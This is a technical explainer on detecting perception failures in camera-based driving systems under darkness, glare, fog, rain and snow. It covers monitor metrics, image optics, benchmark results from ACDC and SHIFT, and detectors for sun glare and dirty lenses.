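# Detecting perception failures caused by day-night transitions and adverse weather in camera-based driving systems

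## What a perception failure is and what a monitor has to do

Many cars now use camera images to steer, brake or warn their drivers. A deep neural network (DNN), a layered model trained on examples rather than programmed with rules, turns those images into a description of the road. Such networks make more errors when the light fades, the sun shines into the lens, or fog, rain or snow hides part of the scene. A run-time monitor watches the camera input, the network or its output during driving and raises an alarm when they appear unreliable. Tesla's cars have such a monitor, which US regulators are investigating after crashes in poor visibility.

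### From camera to planner

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. A camera frame is a grid of pixel values. Software may remove some noise before the network processes the frame layer by layer. In object detection, the network draws and labels boxes around vehicles, people and signs. In semantic segmentation, it assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Some networks skip both and output a steering angle. After object detection, a clean-up step deletes duplicate boxes, and the planner uses the remaining list of objects to predict how the scene will develop and choose a path. The planner therefore does not account for a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

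A perception failure here means an output that misrepresents the road in a way that matters for driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of a lane detector that misplaces the lane in fog, so that the car drifts into the next one. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways an object detector can be wrong: it can miss an object, report one that is not there, misclassify an object, or get its size wrong. Many such errors are harmless. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a missed pedestrian on a crossing with a tree labelled as a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour. It also cites work in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from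 other vehicles.

Engineers try to limit such failures by specifying in advance an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, including light and weather, in which the system is designed to work. Safety claims hold only inside that domain, so the car needs a way to detect when it has left. Checking a rule such as "no driving in heavy rain" can be simple if the car has a rain sensor. But developers often specify the domain incompletely and, as Cheng and colleagues point out, leave the training images to define it implicitly.

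Those images can cover different conditions very unevenly. BDD100K is a public collection of about 100,000 driving images, and *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts them by weather and time of day. Of the 69,863 labelled training images, 5,027 (about 7%) show dawn or dusk, and only 15 of those show fog. A developer could define an ODD that includes all hours and all weather and still train on almost no images of fog at dusk.

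### Where a monitor can attach

A car cannot decide when to stop by measuring its perception network's accuracy on the road, because it does not have the correct answer for each frame. During development, people label the test images by hand, but nobody labels the frames during a drive. If the car had a reliable independent list of pedestrians, it would not need the detector. Engineers can record the drive and label it later, which helps the next software version but not the current journey.

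A network's own confidence score is not a safe way to detect perception failures. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of 0.95 or more.

So every monitor relies on indirect evidence, which it can collect at several points in the chain:

- At the input, it can measure brightness, blur or noise, or compare the image with the training images. Such a monitor needs no access to the network, which makes it easy to develop separately. For the same reason it has no information about that particular network's weak spots.
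- At the inner layers, it can compare the pattern of activity with patterns recorded during training. These values are rich in information, but Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on which layer to watch.
- At the output, it can look for low confidence or for implausible sequences, such as a car that vanishes and reappears from frame to frame. It can also compare the result with a second camera or with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

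### Degraded, unfamiliar and wrong

A monitor may detect that an image is degraded, that it is unfamiliar, or that the network's output for it is wrong, and the monitor's attachment point does not determine which. A degraded image has lost visible information, for example to darkness or fog. An unfamiliar image, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, differs from the training images by some stated measure, whether or not the network errs on it. When driving conditions change, the share of OOD images grows, a process called distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night.

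Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the case for aiming at the wrong output directly. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here x is an image, f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would accept every image in D_f and reject all others. D_f is specific to one network, so a second network trained on the same images will have a different scope and need a different monitor. In contrast, an image's familiarity depends only on the training images, and someone has to decide how much an image can differ from them before it counts as unfamiliar.

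Their own examples show that a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. One network classified 93.7% of small everyday photographs correctly, and still got 80.4% right when they were brightened by a factor of 2. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs would have discarded mostly correct answers. The same kind of network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on, which are as familiar as images can be. Later tests on real road images also found a mismatch between unfamiliarity and error.

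Darkness does not always lead to more errors, either. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for distribution shift, includes a test on BDD100K in which a network only had to identify which kinds of object were present. Accuracy was slightly higher on images taken outside daytime than on a mixture of day and night, probably because tail lights reveal a car even when its outline is too faint for an accurate bounding box. The training images were also split roughly evenly between daytime and other hours, so dark images were degraded but familiar. This task is easy, and the result does not show that perception is reliable at night. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found that eight pedestrian detectors missed significantly more people at night than by day.

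Suppose a camera captures a sharp frame at dusk, with a pale sky and clear lane markings. The detector boxes two cars but misses a pedestrian in a dark coat standing in front of a hedge. An image-quality check would pass this frame. A comparison with the training images might pass it too, because its overall brightness and contrast are ordinary. The error is confined to a small patch, so measures of the whole frame don't reveal it. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) shows a real partial failure of this kind, in which the detector found a nearby vehicle at night but missed pedestrians and buses around it.

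Image degradation is still useful evidence of perception failure. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily across several object detectors as artificial image corruption increased, though some distortions left objects recognisable. But the choice of quality measure matters a good deal. In *FogDrive* (2026), which used synthetic fog, one haze-removal method scored worst on structural similarity to the clear image, below even the untreated foggy image. Yet it was best or joint best for vehicle detection at every fog density, apparently because it exaggerated contrast, which detectors depend on.

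Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish two causes of uncertainty in a model's output. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and can be removed with more data. If fog has reduced a distant car to a few grey pixels, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training can't recover the detail the sensor did not record. If the car is visible but the network's training data included only 15 foggy twilight images, much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Real scenes often involve both. Developers can estimate aleatoric uncertainty by adding a network output that predicts the noise, and epistemic uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers differ. Both estimates are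 approximate, and either can be low when the network is wrong.

### What follows an alarm

Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, list the usual responses to a detected failure: hand control to a human, switch to a less capable but safer system, or enter a fail-safe mode. In a car, that means a driver takeover, slower driving or a safe stop. Each has drawbacks. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may itself be unsafe on a motorway. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* calls for the smallest intervention that keeps the car safe, because a car that stopped whenever its perception was uncertain would avoid most perception failures but have no practical use.

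A gentler response is to adjust the detector when image quality is poor. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), a pedestrian detector missed more people as image quality fell, although most of the people it reported were real. The system therefore switched to more cautious detection on poor images. In 377 images it then found a larger share of the pedestrians, and in 25 images a smaller share of its reports were correct. This trade-off seems good if the planner can tolerate a few false detections.

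Any response also needs time. Detection delay is the time between the onset of a harmful condition and the alarm. Warning time is the time between the alarm and the failure or crash it is meant to prevent. Suppose a car enters fog, the alarm comes two seconds later, and the network stops detecting the vehicle ahead three seconds after that. The detection delay is two seconds and the warning time is three seconds. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so if a monitor needs ten frames from a camera running at 10 frames a second, the car travels 30 metres before the driver or the brakes can begin to react.

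### Measuring a monitor

The measures below apply to the monitor's alarms. Papers on object detection use the same terms for boxes around objects, so the two uses are easy to confuse.

- A true positive (TP) is an alarm on a real failure, and a false positive (FP) is an alarm on a harmless frame or time window.
- A true negative (TN) is silence on a harmless frame or window, and a false negative (FN) is silence on a failure.
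- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of failures that the monitor catches. The miss rate is the remainder.
- The false alarm rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless frames or windows on which it raises an alarm.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUROC) summarises it in one number. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless frame, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing monitors, but a car runs at one threshold, and a monitor with a high AUROC can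 still perform poorly at the low false alarm rates that drivers would accept.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of a monitor's practical effect: safety gain is the danger it removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used these measures to evaluate two monitors for a network that locates runways in synthetic landing images. They trained the network on clear daylight scenes and then added artificial fog. One monitor checked the input image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. The other compared values from the layer just before the network's output with those from correct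 detections in training. In the heaviest fog, the network erred on 29.3% of images.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image properties | 96% | 94% | 30% |
| Layer values | 27% | 13% | 47% |

The image monitor caught 96% of the errors on foggy images, but it rejected about 95% of all foggy images, so random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 95% of the errors. It detected the fog but barely distinguished the foggy images the network would get wrong from those it would get right. The layer monitor distinguished them somewhat better but missed nearly three quarters of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection acceptable because such corruption is rare, but that argument is weaker for a car in a region with foggy winters.

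Comparing a monitor with random alarms is generally sensible. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), two of the monitors did no better than random ones at catching misperceptions.

Even a low false alarm rate can be too high, because a camera produces so many frames. At 30 frames a second, an hour of driving produces 108,000 frames, so a false alarm rate of 1% per frame would mean about 1,080 false alarms in an uneventful hour. Many of these would come in bursts, because neighbouring frames look alike, and a designer can merge them or have the monitor judge whole time windows instead of single frames. Without merging, the rate would have to be about 0.001% per frame to get one false alarm an hour.

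Windows do not remove the other difficulty, which is that failures are rare. Take 10,000 time windows, of which 1% contain a failure, and a monitor that catches 95% of failures and raises an alarm on 5% of the rest. It catches 95 of the 100 failures. It also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 harmless windows. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general, if p is the share of windows with a failure, r the recall and a the false alarm rate, then

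precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)a)

The same monitor's precision drops to about 2% when one window in a thousand contains a failure, and rises to 95% on a test set where half of them do. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows the share of failures in the test set. Researchers often build test sets with far more fog, glare or darkness than a driver would meet in a normal month.

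## How darkness, glare, fog, rain and snow degrade the image and the network's output

Perception failures in poor conditions usually result from some combination of the camera, the surroundings and the object to be detected. In *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, Williams (2025) gives the example of a hazy scene in which YOLOv8, a popular object detector, missed a car. The sun, the mist and the other car's headlights may have hidden it by producing weak light, glare and motion blur. Williams describes these effects without measuring them, but basic optics gives a good idea of how much a camera loses at each step.

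### Low light

A camera pixel counts photons, the particles of light that reach it while the shutter is open. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives N of them on average will record a few more in one frame and a few less in the next. The typical size of this variation is √N, and so

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √N = √N

Suppose a pedestrian's coat sends 10,000 photons to a pixel by day and the hedge behind it sends 11,000. The noise is about 100 photons, so the difference between coat and hedge is ten times the noise. With 100 times less light, the coat sends 100 photons and the hedge 110. The noise falls only to about 10 photons, so the coat's signal-to-noise ratio drops from 100 to 10. The noise is now as large as the difference between coat and hedge, and a single pixel no longer reliably separates them.

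A network can combine many pixels, so it may still detect a nearby pedestrian but miss a distant one who covers only a few. The sensor's electronics also add a roughly constant amount of noise. This hardly matters by day, but it makes the darkest parts of a night image noisier than the formula suggests.

In the dark, a camera can amplify the signal to brighten the image, but this amplifies the noise equally. It can also collect more photons by keeping the shutter open for longer, but this blurs anything that moves across the frame during the exposure. At 108 km/h, a car travels one metre in an exposure of 1/30 of a second. If the camera shows an object one metre wide and 10 metres away as 100 pixels wide, a road sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side would smear across about 33 pixels, while the same sign 50 metres ahead would smear across just over one. Long exposures therefore mostly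 blur nearby objects at the roadside, including people about to step into the road.

### Bright light in a dark scene

Dusk adds a second difficulty because the sky can still be bright when the road is dark. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light it can record in one frame. A simple 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels. If the camera sets its exposure so that the sky just fits, a hedge 1,000 times darker gets level 0, and so does a coat half as bright as the hedge. If it exposes for the hedge instead, the sky and everything in front of it turn white. Later processing can't recover detail from an area that is uniformly black or white.

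Most real cameras do better than this because they compress the brightness scale to keep more levels for the shadows. Car cameras often also combine several exposures of different lengths. But objects move between exposures, which can leave double edges, and compression does not remove the noise in the shadows.

At a tunnel exit, the same problem develops within about a second. The camera has adapted to the dark tunnel, so the road outside appears as a white patch until the exposure adjusts. If that takes ten frames at 30 frames a second, a car at 108 km/h travels 10 metres in that time. Oncoming headlights at night have a similar effect on a smaller part of the image.

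A low sun turns the image around it white and also reduces contrast elsewhere, because some of its light scatters on the windscreen and inside the lens and spreads over the rest of the image. Dirty glass makes this worse. For example, a lane marking with a brightness of 100 is twice as bright as asphalt with a brightness of 50. If scattered sunlight adds 200 to both, they become 300 and 250, and the marking is only 1.2 times as bright. Glare detectors often look for the white patch, which is easier to find than the general loss of contrast.

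### Fog

Fog droplets remove some of the light that travels from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight from other directions into the lens. A standard model combines the two effects:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, I is the brightness the camera records, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, and it depends on the distance d and the fog's density β. Two objects at the same distance receive the same added term A(1 − t), so the difference in their recorded brightness is t times what it would be in clear air.

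Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, exp(−100β) = 0.02, which gives a β of about 0.039 per metre. At 50 metres, t = exp(−0.039 × 50), or about 0.14. So 14% of the contrast is left at half the visibility distance. At 25 metres about 38% is left, and at 10 metres about 68%. (Some standards use 5% instead of 2%, in which case 22% would remain at half the visibility distance.)

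If a dark car has a brightness of 40, the road 100 and the fog 200, a camera 50 metres away records about 177 for the car and 186 for the road. The fog has reduced the difference between them from 60 levels to between 8 and 9. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt, with a one-second reaction time. At about that distance, the network would have to detect the dark car from a difference of 8 or 9 levels.

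Many haze-removal methods estimate t and A and reverse the equation. This restores the contrast but also divides the camera's noise by t, so at 50 metres in this fog the noise grows about sevenfold. The model also assumes uniform fog in daylight. At night, the car's headlights illuminate the droplets just ahead, and the light they scatter back can hide objects that would be visible with weaker lights.

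### Rain and snow

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, so some of a car's headlight beam returns to its camera. When water fills the gaps in the surface, the road acts more like a mirror and reflects most of the beam forward, away from the car. This makes the road look darker and the lane markings fainter. Oncoming headlights and traffic lights also reflect off the wet road as long streaks. A network may mistake a bright streak for a lane marking or a reflected car for a real one.

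A raindrop on the windscreen acts as a small lens a few centimetres from the camera and far out of focus. It appears in the image as a blurred disc, where light from one part of the scene covers another. The drop stays in the same place in the frame until the wiper or the wind removes it, so it can hide a distant pedestrian for many frames. Falling drops pass quickly and usually do less harm, although heavy rain lowers the contrast of distant objects much as fog does.

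Snow can make perception difficult even in a sharp, well-exposed image. When it covers the lane markings and the kerb, the camera cannot record where they are. Falling flakes close to the lens also appear as large bright spots, particularly in the headlights.

### Why a network trained on clear days makes errors

A DNN learns whatever visual cues separated the classes in its training images. Its early layers respond to edges and local contrast, and later layers combine those responses into textures, shapes and typical layouts. In clear daytime images, the sky is bright, the road is an even grey and people have crisp outlines. Fog weakens the early layers' response to an outline until it falls below the level that later layers learned to respond to. Noise creates false edges. At night the sky is as dark as the buildings, so brightness no longer helps to tell them apart.

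The type of error depends on the task. A segmentation network normally has no "cannot tell" option, so it assigns a class even to a black patch with no evidence of what is there. An object detector usually discards low-confidence boxes, so it misses objects when the evidence is weak. More training can reduce the epistemic part of these errors but not the aleatoric part.

How quickly conditions change also matters. A tunnel exit causes a large difference between neighbouring frames, and the worst usually passes in a second or two. Dusk is much slower. If the light falls a hundredfold in 30 minutes, a camera running at 30 frames a second records 54,000 frames, each less than 0.01% darker than the one before, so comparing neighbouring frames would not reveal the change. Automatic exposure hides it further by keeping the average brightness almost constant while noise and blur increase.

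A gradual change in the image can still cause a sudden change in the output. Suppose a detector reports objects when its confidence is at least 0.5, and its confidence in a typical pedestrian 40 metres away falls from 0.9 to 0.45 over those 30 minutes. For most of that time the planner's list of objects looks the same as it does by day, but such pedestrians start to disappear from the list once confidence falls below 0.5.

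### Measured losses on real images

Measuring the effect of weather and light requires keeping everything else constant, which the usual comparison does not do. *FRIEREN* (2025) tested a segmentation network on images taken in bad conditions, without further training. The network scored 61.9%, down from 81.9% on Cityscapes, a collection of clear daytime street scenes. But the bad-condition images also came from a different camera and different places, so the 20-point drop is not due to the conditions alone.

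Those bad-condition images came from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded several days of driving in Switzerland and selected 1,006 images at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense, and each recording had just one of the four. They then drove the same routes on clear days and used GPS to match each image with a clear one from nearly the same position.

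The clear images also helped with labelling. Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the adverse image alone. They then used the clear image and the original video to fill in regions they had left blank and correct mistakes. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image. This process produced correct labels even for areas that people could not make out in the adverse image, which are often where a monitor should raise an alarm.

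Scores on ACDC are usually mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to it (the intersection) divided by the number that belong to the class, were assigned to it, or both (the union). If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network marks 80 pixels as a person, 60 of them correctly, the score is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60), or 50%. The mIoU is the average of these scores over 19 classes.

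In an extended version of the dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues also labelled 1,503 of the clear images, which allows a much fairer comparison. The table shows the mIoU of two networks, the older DeepLabv2 and a newer one based on SegFormer. Two rows show results for networks trained only on Cityscapes. The other two show results for separate copies trained on either clear or adverse ACDC images, each tested in the kind of conditions it was trained on.

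| Network and training | Clear images | Adverse images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, Cityscapes only | 51.7 | 38.0 | 13.7 |
| DeepLabv2, same conditions as test | 62.5 | 55.3 | 7.2 |
| SegFormer-based, Cityscapes only | 68.4 | 56.8 | 11.6 |
| SegFormer-based, same conditions as test | 72.4 | 67.8 | 4.6 |

With the same camera and region, the networks scored about 12 to 14 points lower in bad conditions than in clear ones. This is the best of the four estimates of how much weather and darkness degrade a network trained on clear days, but the clear test set had 500 images and the adverse one 2,000. The camera was also outside the windscreen for the clear and night images and behind it for fog, rain and snow, so some of the loss may come from the glass.

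Night was the hardest condition. A third network, DeepLabv3+, was trained only on clear daytime images and scored 50.0% in rain, 45.7% in fog, 42.0% in snow and 25.0% at night. The classes most affected also depended on the condition. Among copies of this network trained separately for each condition, the snow copy scored lowest on roads and pavements, which look alike under snow, and the night copy scored lowest on buildings, vegetation, signs and sky. People were hardest to segment in fog, where the score was 53.5%, compared with 78.2% in snow, probably because low contrast does most harm to small, distant figures.

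The results for object detection were less clear. A standard detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 25.9% on the clear images and 20.8% on the adverse ones. Yet its score for cars rose from 45.4% to 51.9%, and its score for pedestrians hardly changed. A second detector also did slightly better on cars in the adverse images. This is probably because the matched images show the same streets with different traffic, so the cars in the adverse images may have been closer or less hidden. The overall drop of 5 points is therefore a weak estimate of how much bad conditions affect object detection.

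### How far training closes the gap

Training on adverse images considerably narrowed the gap between clear and adverse scores in the table, from 13.7 to 7.2 points for the older network and from 11.6 to 4.6 for the newer one. The copies trained on adverse images had 1,600 labelled examples and those trained on clear images had 800, so the true remaining gap may be somewhat larger. Even 100 labelled adverse images raised DeepLabv2's score from 38.0% to 47.1%.

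A network's accuracy in bad conditions depends on which conditions its training images show. When copies of DeepLabv3+ were each trained on a single condition and tested on night images, the copy trained on night images scored 59.2%, and those trained on rain, fog and snow scored 46.0%, 40.7% and 38.0%. All four scored well above the 25.0% of the network trained on clear days, so training on one bad condition helps somewhat in another. The night-trained copy did much better in the other conditions than the other copies did at night. Networks trained on all four conditions together generally beat those trained on only one, which suggests that a car does not need a separate network for each condition.

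Training on bad weather does not have to harm performance in good weather either. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network called HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together. It scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, about as well as or better than copies trained on each dataset alone.

Labelling an image takes more than three hours, so many researchers try to adapt networks with unlabelled adverse images. Typically the network labels these images itself and trains on the more reliable of those labels. Early attempts often failed. ADVENT, a method that had worked well for moving from computer-generated to real images, lowered DeepLabv2's score from 38.0% to 32.7%. Later methods did far better. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reported 72.9% and *Ultra* (2026) reported 73.0%. Both used newer network designs than DeepLabv2,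 so better adaptation explains only part of the improvement.

Networks trained on labelled images have improved more slowly. HRNet already reached 75.0% after training on ACDC's labels, and *LiDSeg* (2026) reached 75.1% with a network designed to need little computing power. The strongest network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained, ViT-Adapter, scored 78.4% on ACDC, compared with 85.2% on Cityscapes.

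Networks still perform worst at night. HRNet scored between 74.7% and 77.7% in fog, rain and snow but 65.3% at night, and *LiDSeg* found night hardest too. A high average can also hide poor results for the most vulnerable road users. ViT-Adapter scored 96.4% on road surface but 48.8% on riders, a class that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Because mIoU counts pixels, missing a distant pedestrian entirely barely lowers the score.

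### Simulated changes of light and weather

ACDC has no images of dusk, and its images are too far apart in time to show a condition getting worse. A simulator can fill both gaps. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) uses the open driving simulator CARLA to produce 4,250 sequences under constant conditions and 600 in which the light or the weather changes continuously. In those 600, day turns into night, or clear air into fog, rain or cloud, and then the change reverses. The changes happen at three speeds, and the fastest is a hundred times as fast as the slowest.

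They trained networks on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other constant conditions. They measured object detection with mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or places boxes inaccurately. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A network that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has a gap of 30 percentage points.

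| Condition | Segmentation, mIoU (%) | Object detection, mAP (%) | Calibration error in segmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 | 14.2 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 | 48.8 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 | 64.3 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 | 43.7 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 | 64.7 |

Results at dawn and dusk were clearly worse than by day but better than at night. The same condition could affect one task much more than another. Rain reduced segmentation scores by 29 points and object detection scores by fewer than 6, while fog cut the detection score by more than half. Reflections on a wet road may cause the network to mislabel many pixels without hiding the cars, whereas fog hides distant cars altogether. Errors in estimating distance and motion roughly doubled at dawn or dusk but rose much less in fog.

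The last column matters most for run-time monitoring. Accuracy fell at dusk and in fog, but confidence did not fall with it, so a monitor that relied on the network's confidence would have missed many errors. Sun and colleagues also tried to improve the confidence estimate, either by running the network several times with random parts switched off or by averaging several separately trained networks. Averaging networks reduced the calibration error from 43.7% to 18.7% at dawn or dusk, but the error at night was still 36.9%.

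These figures may be too pessimistic for real roads. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on real photographs from BDD100K, where the calibration error was 9.6% on clear days, 10.6% at dawn or dusk and 48.6% at night. The night figure confirms the simulated result, but the error at dawn or dusk was barely higher than on clear days. The 9.7% error in real fog is weak evidence, because Sakaridis and colleagues counted only 23 foggy images among the 10,000 in BDD100K that have segmentation labels.

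The gradual sequences made it possible to test networks that keep training during driving, updating on every frame, without labels, to make their predictions more confident. As day turned into night, such a network became more accurate at night, but when daylight returned, it did not regain its original daytime accuracy. Slower changes also called for smaller updates, and the speed of a weather change is not known in advance. Sun and colleagues conclude that a network adapted this way is not safe to use again in the conditions it originally trained for.

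Adapting the network in small steps, through intermediate levels of darkness, raised its night score from 42.8% to 47.3%. Adapting it directly to night images raised it to 45.3%. Both gains are small compared with the 41 points lost between day and night. In fog, both approaches made the network perform worse than it did without adaptation.

### Which weather parameters matter most

In a more recent simulator study, Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) directly compared the effects of different kinds of weather on a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied cloud, rain, fog density and the sun's height and direction, with three settings for each. Combined with four levels of obstruction in front of the sign, this gave 972 scenarios, and a second round with more extreme settings added 1,056. Five object detectors, all trained on everyday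 photographs, each produced a confidence score for the presence of a stop sign. The researchers considered the result safe if the average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

Fog density and the height of the sun had the most influence. Denser fog lowered YOLOv8's confidence at every level of obstruction, including when the sign was fully visible. The researchers used variation in the predictions as their indicator of unreliable perception, and it was greatest in dense fog with the sun 10° below the horizon.

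The individual cases are harder to interpret because all the bad-weather cases the paper describes in detail also involve a partly hidden or altered sign. Conditions made a large difference in two cases that share an altered sign. Average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in clear air with a high sun, and about 0.02 in dense fog with the sun 10° above the horizon. In another pair, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. Confidence reached 0.75 at 13.55 metres in clear daytime weather and at 11 to 12 metres in a mixture of cloud, rain, fog and darkness. Both distances were far too short to stop in, so the ambulance alone was enough to cause the failure, and the worse conditions shortened the distance by only about 2 metres.

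The result for the sun's height mostly reflects the difference between day and night. The first round placed the sun 10° below the horizon, 23° above it and 57° above it, which leaves out sunset and the low sun that dazzles drivers. One case in the second round is supposed to show severe glare, but the sun is again 10° below the horizon, where it could not shine directly into a real camera. In that case, the average confidence at the stopping distance was the same as for the altered sign in clear daylight.

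Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the simulator. CARLA's weather is simplified, its images are not photorealistic, and its cameras produce sharp pictures even at high speed, so the study leaves out motion blur. They also tested only one kind of object. SHIFT was made with the same simulator, so its similar ranking of fog and night as the worst conditions for object detection is not independent support. ACDC is more useful here because its images are real. On these images, Faster R-CNN trained on clear scenes also did worst at night (14.4%), followed by fog (19.7%), rain (23.9%) and snow (29.2%).

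The NIST team also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person. At 25 mph, none of the detectors detected the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance, so checking for disagreement between them would not have caught this failure.

### Crashes at dawn and dusk

None of these tests measured crashes. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most comparable situations, automated vehicles were less likely to crash. At dawn and dusk, however, the estimated likelihood of a crash was 5.25 times as high for automated driving as for human drivers.

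A matched case-control study takes crashes that have already happened, pairs those that are similar in other respects, and compares how often a feature such as twilight appears in each group. The 5.25 is a ratio of odds. For example, if 2 in every 100 crashes involving human-driven vehicles happened at dawn or dusk, about 10 in every 100 crashes involving automated vehicles would.

The study can't establish that the cameras failed because of the light. Crash reports do not normally record what the network detected, so they can't show whether it missed a pedestrian or detected one correctly and the planner responded badly. In many crashes another driver runs into the automated car from behind, and poor light may have affected that driver. Automated vehicles often carry lidar and radar, neither of which depends on daylight. Test fleets may also drive more at certain hours or report minor crashes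 more consistently than human drivers do, and matching removes such differences only if the records contain them. Investigators would need the camera images and the network's output from the seconds before a twilight crash to attribute it to a perception failure.

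## Detecting the condition itself: glare, dirty lenses and low visibility

The most direct monitors check whether the camera has a clear view of the road, not whether the network's output is correct. Each one measures a known problem, such as sun glare, dirt on the lens or fog, and raises an alarm when the measurement passes a limit.

### Sun glare

A glare detector takes a camera image and marks the area that the sun or its reflection has washed out. *Let The Sunshine in* (Yahiaoui, Uřičář and colleagues, 2020) presents two detectors for surround-view cameras, which cover all sides of a car. One uses classical image processing, and the other is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a DNN that scans the image with small learned filters.

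*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, describes the classical method of detecting glare. Software converts the colours of the image and selects the pixels brighter than a threshold, which it adapts to the image. It then uses geometric filters to discard areas of the wrong shape, and groups the remaining pixels into patches. A white van in sunshine might still pass these tests. A CNN can also use the rest of the scene, which should help it tell the van from the sun. The images for this work included direct sun, glare on dry roads, and wet roads where reflections hid the lane markings.

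Training a CNN to find glare normally requires someone to label the glare by hand, which is hard because glare has no sharp edge to trace. Williams lists a self-supervised glare network that Chen, Liu and Pei presented in 2021. Self-supervised training takes its labels from the data instead of from human annotators. For glare, software could add artificial glare to clear images and use the exact pixels it changed as labels. However, the network might then learn to recognise artificial glare and miss real glare.

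Glare also looks different between cameras, depending on shutter speed and exposure. *Robust Glare Detection* (2021) gives this as the reason a general detector is hard to build, and provides a dataset with images from several cameras. Yahiaoui and colleagues had already made their own dataset because no public one existed. Error rates from separate datasets are hard to compare, and a manufacturer would have to measure them again on its own camera.

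### Dirty lenses

There is more evidence on detectors for mud, ice and water on the lens. For *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) collected 76,448 images from the surround-view cameras of the car-parts supplier Valeo. Annotators outlined each dirty area and labelled it opaque if they could not tell what was behind it, or transparent if the scene was blurred but its colours still came through. The network classifies either a whole image of 1280 × 800 pixels or each tile of 64 × 64 pixels within it.

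The network detected between 98.9% and 99.9% of the dirty tiles, depending on the camera, but only 59% to 71% of the tiles it reported as dirty really were. Precision was lowest for the front camera, where about four in ten reports were false. The detector is meant to trigger a jet of warm water, so each false report wastes water from a small tank. The network also often misclassified motion blur at high speed as transparent dirt.

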